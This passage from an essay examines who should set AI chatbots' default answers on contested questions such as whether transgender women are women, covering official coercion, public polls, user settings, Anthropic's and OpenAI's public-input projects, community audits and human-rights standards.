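Officials may still criticise a chatbot, and the boundary between criticism and coercion is not always obvious. Bailey had himself accused officials of coercion as a lead plaintiff in *Murthy v. Missouri*, which alleged that the Biden administration had pressed social networks to remove posts about Covid-19 and vaccines. The Supreme Court dismissed that case because the plaintiffs could not show standing to sue.

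Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School doubts that legal protection is enough. She told Platformer that it matters little if companies would rather appease officials than resist them. A developer can change a default without announcing it, so officials could coerce a company into changing its chatbot's answers and leave outsiders with nothing to challenge in court. Laws requiring companies to publish their rules would make such changes easier to detect, which is a good reason to prefer them to rules about the answers themselves.

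### Whom the public trusts

Polls suggest that many people want governments involved in regulating AI content but don't trust them to do it well. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* reports a survey of 33 countries by The Future of Free Speech, the think tank its author heads. In every country except Taiwan, at least a plurality wanted governments and technology companies to regulate AI content together. Fewer than half of respondents in every country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag.

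The article also cites a Pew survey in which nearly six in ten American adults believed the government would not regulate AI adequately. In a poll that FIRE ran in May 2025, 69 per cent were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. Respondents were more evenly split on whether to prioritise free speech in politics, even if it meant tolerating some deceptive content (47 per cent), or protection from misinformation (41 per cent).

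FIRE and The Future of Free Speech both campaign for free expression, and their choice of questions reflects that. Even so, the public in their polls was more willing to restrict AI than they are. The polls are less helpful on the request about transgender women, because someone who wants companies and governments to share the job could favor any of the three answers.

### Settings chosen by users

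User settings appear to avoid the argument. A gender-critical user could choose definitions based on sex, and a transgender user could choose definitions based on gender identity, without either having to persuade the other. The FIRE article calls this general approach "User Empowerment" and argues that AI is a tool, and that the law should punish people who use it for fraud or harassment but leave controversial opinions alone. OpenAI says it invests in personalisation because no single set of behaviours will suit everyone.

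A setting needs a default, though. If a million people use a chatbot and 5 per cent of them change the setting, the other 950,000 get whatever the company chose. The company could make everyone choose when they sign up, but then someone who only wants a recipe would have to take a position on gender first. Some people would skip the question, and others would reach the model through a shop's or a bank's website and never see it. Someone also has to word the options, and labelling one "biological sex" would give a very different impression from labelling it "sex assigned at birth".

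The chatbot could guess from the user's wording if they wrote "men who say they're women", but this fails for the request above because "transgender woman" is the usual term and many gender-critical people use it too.

The main objection to settings is that they confirm what people already think, which is also the main objection to copying a user's vocabulary. Settings can also affect people who never chose them, such as a transgender colleague mentioned in a letter. Supporters can answer that the letter's writer could have typed the same pronouns unaided. Supporters can also limit the settings to vocabulary and advocacy, so that a user could change what "woman" means in the chatbot's replies but not what it says about prostate cancer or the law on single-sex spaces. That limit is sensible, but someone has to decide which statements users can change.

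OpenAI acknowledges in *Collective alignment* that "the defaults of a model are powerful" and suggests that later work could define several defaults for different value systems. The company would then have to decide which one a new user gets.

### Asking a cross-section of the public

If a default is unavoidable, companies could ask the people who will live with it to help choose it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023 (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them to help pick rules for a chatbot. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, and their recruitment firm could not balance the sample by race.

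Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and could then add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275. A statistical method sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and the researchers scored every statement for agreement across both groups:

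score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Multiplying protects the smaller group, because a statement that one group rejects gets a low score however popular it is with the other. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent agreement in each to reach it.

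The statements and votes below are invented to show how the method would treat the request.

| Statement | Group A agrees (per cent) | Group B agrees (per cent) | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be respectful | 95 | 92 | 0.87 | Yes |
| The AI should explain both meanings of "woman" | 80 | 75 | 0.60 | No |
| The AI should say that transgender women are women | 85 | 15 | 0.13 | No |
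| The AI should say that transgender women are not women | 10 | 70 | 0.07 | No |

Even a compromise supported by three-quarters of each group would fail. The method finds common ground by discarding whatever people disagree about, so it is least useful for the disputes where developers most need guidance.

The 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) do not mention gender identity or transgender people. One principle is to accept people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds, and another is to oppose sexism and discrimination over "sexual preference". The researchers excluded a statement that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" because too few participants agreed with it. This exclusion is the closest the results come to a finding on the politics of gender,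 but it doesn't show that participants wanted DEI principles in the model.

Some of the principles would conflict on the request. Under these principles, the model should choose the response that sticks most closely to "facts rather than opinion", the one that shows all sides, and the one that is most accepting of different people. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants how to weigh the principles against each other, and left that to the model.

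They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes. One dimension was gender identity, but the test didn't cover how a model defines "woman". The public's model said the moon landings were real, while the other declined to give a view. But the public's model refused to answer political survey questions more often. Its answer about transgender women would therefore depend on whether it treated the question as a matter of evidence or opinion.

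OpenAI's 2025 project asked people to judge examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. All of them had to be able to read English. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI did not publish a separate result for gender.

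The consultation was advisory, because OpenAI kept the final say. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the resulting changes. OpenAI clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, which would cover the sports post for either side. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular readers, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass individual targeting. It may well have been right to overrule them.

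In January 2026 OpenAI published the participants' reasons. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, collected about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 prompts. For each prompt, participants had rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). One version of the scoring gives each criterion a weight:

weight = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it

Suppose sixteen people rate the criterion "say that a transgender woman is a woman", and nine give it +10 while seven give it −10. Its weight is the average rating, 1.25, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters, 2, which gives 2.5. If all sixteen give "explain both meanings" +6, its weight is 12. Strong opposing ratings largely cancel out, so a criterion with mild agreement gets more weight. That may be a reasonable way to choose a default, but it is a decision about whose preferences count,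 and Hitzig and colleagues accept that no single method of combining preferences is correct.

Under this method, only the person who wrote in a new criterion rated it. If one participant added "say yes" and rated it +10, it would therefore have a weight of 10, four times the weight of the criterion on which sixteen people were split.

None of the examples in the *CoVal* post is about gender identity. In the closest one, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Two of the four main criteria for a good answer are that it has a neutral tone without personal opinions and that it affirms same-sex relationships as being as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. OpenAI's method was supposed to select criteria that don't conflict, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would say these two conflict. GPT-5's reasoning version satisfied all four while offering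 sample wording for both affirming and traditional families, so the grader evidently applied the criterion about same-sex relationships loosely.

Supporters of consultation can still argue that the process is fair. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people may accept principles they dislike if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. For the request, the organizers of such a procedure would first have to decide which public to consult. OpenAI's participants included people in the Netherlands and Kenya, and an average of the two countries' views might suit neither. Letting people discuss the question before voting, as a citizens' assembly does, would also help. Neither company's participants did this.

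### Audits by affected communities

A representative sample of 1,000 people might include only a few transgender people, although the defaults matter more to them than to most. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, argue that affected communities notice harms that overall scores miss.

They tested the idea at a workshop attached to EurIPS 2025, a European AI conference. Sixteen queer participants split into four groups, each considering one type of system: a therapy chatbot for queer young people, a free chatbot paid for by personalised advertising, a filter for sexually explicit images, or the labelling of hateful content by paid workers. In 30 minutes, each group sorted the harms it could foresee into four categories: what the system produces, what behaviour it encourages, whom it connects people with or cuts them off from, and the terms on which people use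 it. The participants also traced each harm to a stage of development.

All four groups traced harms back to the earliest stages, when developers define the problem and collect the data. The group on image filters asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition followed, and one could ask the same about the definition of "woman". The group on therapy chatbots worried that therapy transcripts would pass on old prejudices, because the profession once treated being queer as an illness. It also recognised that a chatbot might do more good than harm for someone who could not safely see a therapist.

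This is weak evidence that community audits work better than other kinds. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ordinary audit to compare theirs with, that shared worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar findings, and that the participants were AI specialists, not typical users. The groups also audited types of system instead of real products, and none of them judged an answer about what a woman is.

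The larger difficulty is deciding which communities the answer affects. Transgender women have an obvious stake, and gender-critical women say they do too. Queer auditors would probably mark "no" as a harm, gender-critical auditors would mark "yes" as one, and both would be sincere.

A defender of audits can reply that the auditors' job is to find problems, and someone else can make the decision. A company could commission both groups and compare their worksheets. The groups might well agree on some faults, such as an answer that mocks the person asking or leaves out medical information a transgender woman needs. Fixing those faults would improve the reply whichever definition it used, but the company would still have to choose the definition.

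### Human-rights standards and independent bodies

Human-rights law offers rules that no chatbot company wrote. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama used it as their benchmark for choosing their 2024 prompts. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict speech only through a clear law, for a recognised purpose such as protecting other people's rights, and no more than necessary. The United Nations has also asked companies to respect human rights, and a developer could adopt the same tests voluntarily.

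They count strongly against refusing the request. A company might legitimately want to spare transgender users a hurtful answer, but it could do so by explaining the disagreement politely. Refusing to discuss the question at all therefore restricts more than necessary.

The tests are much less useful for choosing between the three answers. Neither a civil "yes" nor a civil "no" is incitement, and the Covenant doesn't define "woman". In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the UK had violated a transgender woman's rights by refusing to recognise her gender in law. The ruling supports telling European users that states must provide for legal recognition, but it doesn't determine what "woman" means in ordinary speech or in a statute such as the UK's Equality Act.

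Standards also vary by region. Susie Alegre, an international human rights lawyer, told Index on Censorship that free-expression law in Europe and the UK does not protect hate speech, though American law often does. A body that applied human-rights rules to one global default would have to decide how to handle speech that only some countries protect.

Supporters can reply that an independent body would at least have to give reasons, which a company's raters never do in public. It could apply the same tests to complaints from transgender and gender-critical users and publish its decisions. The closest existing example is the Oversight Board, which has already tested several companies' chatbots. But Meta funds the board through a trust, and the board cannot change what ChatGPT or Grok answers.
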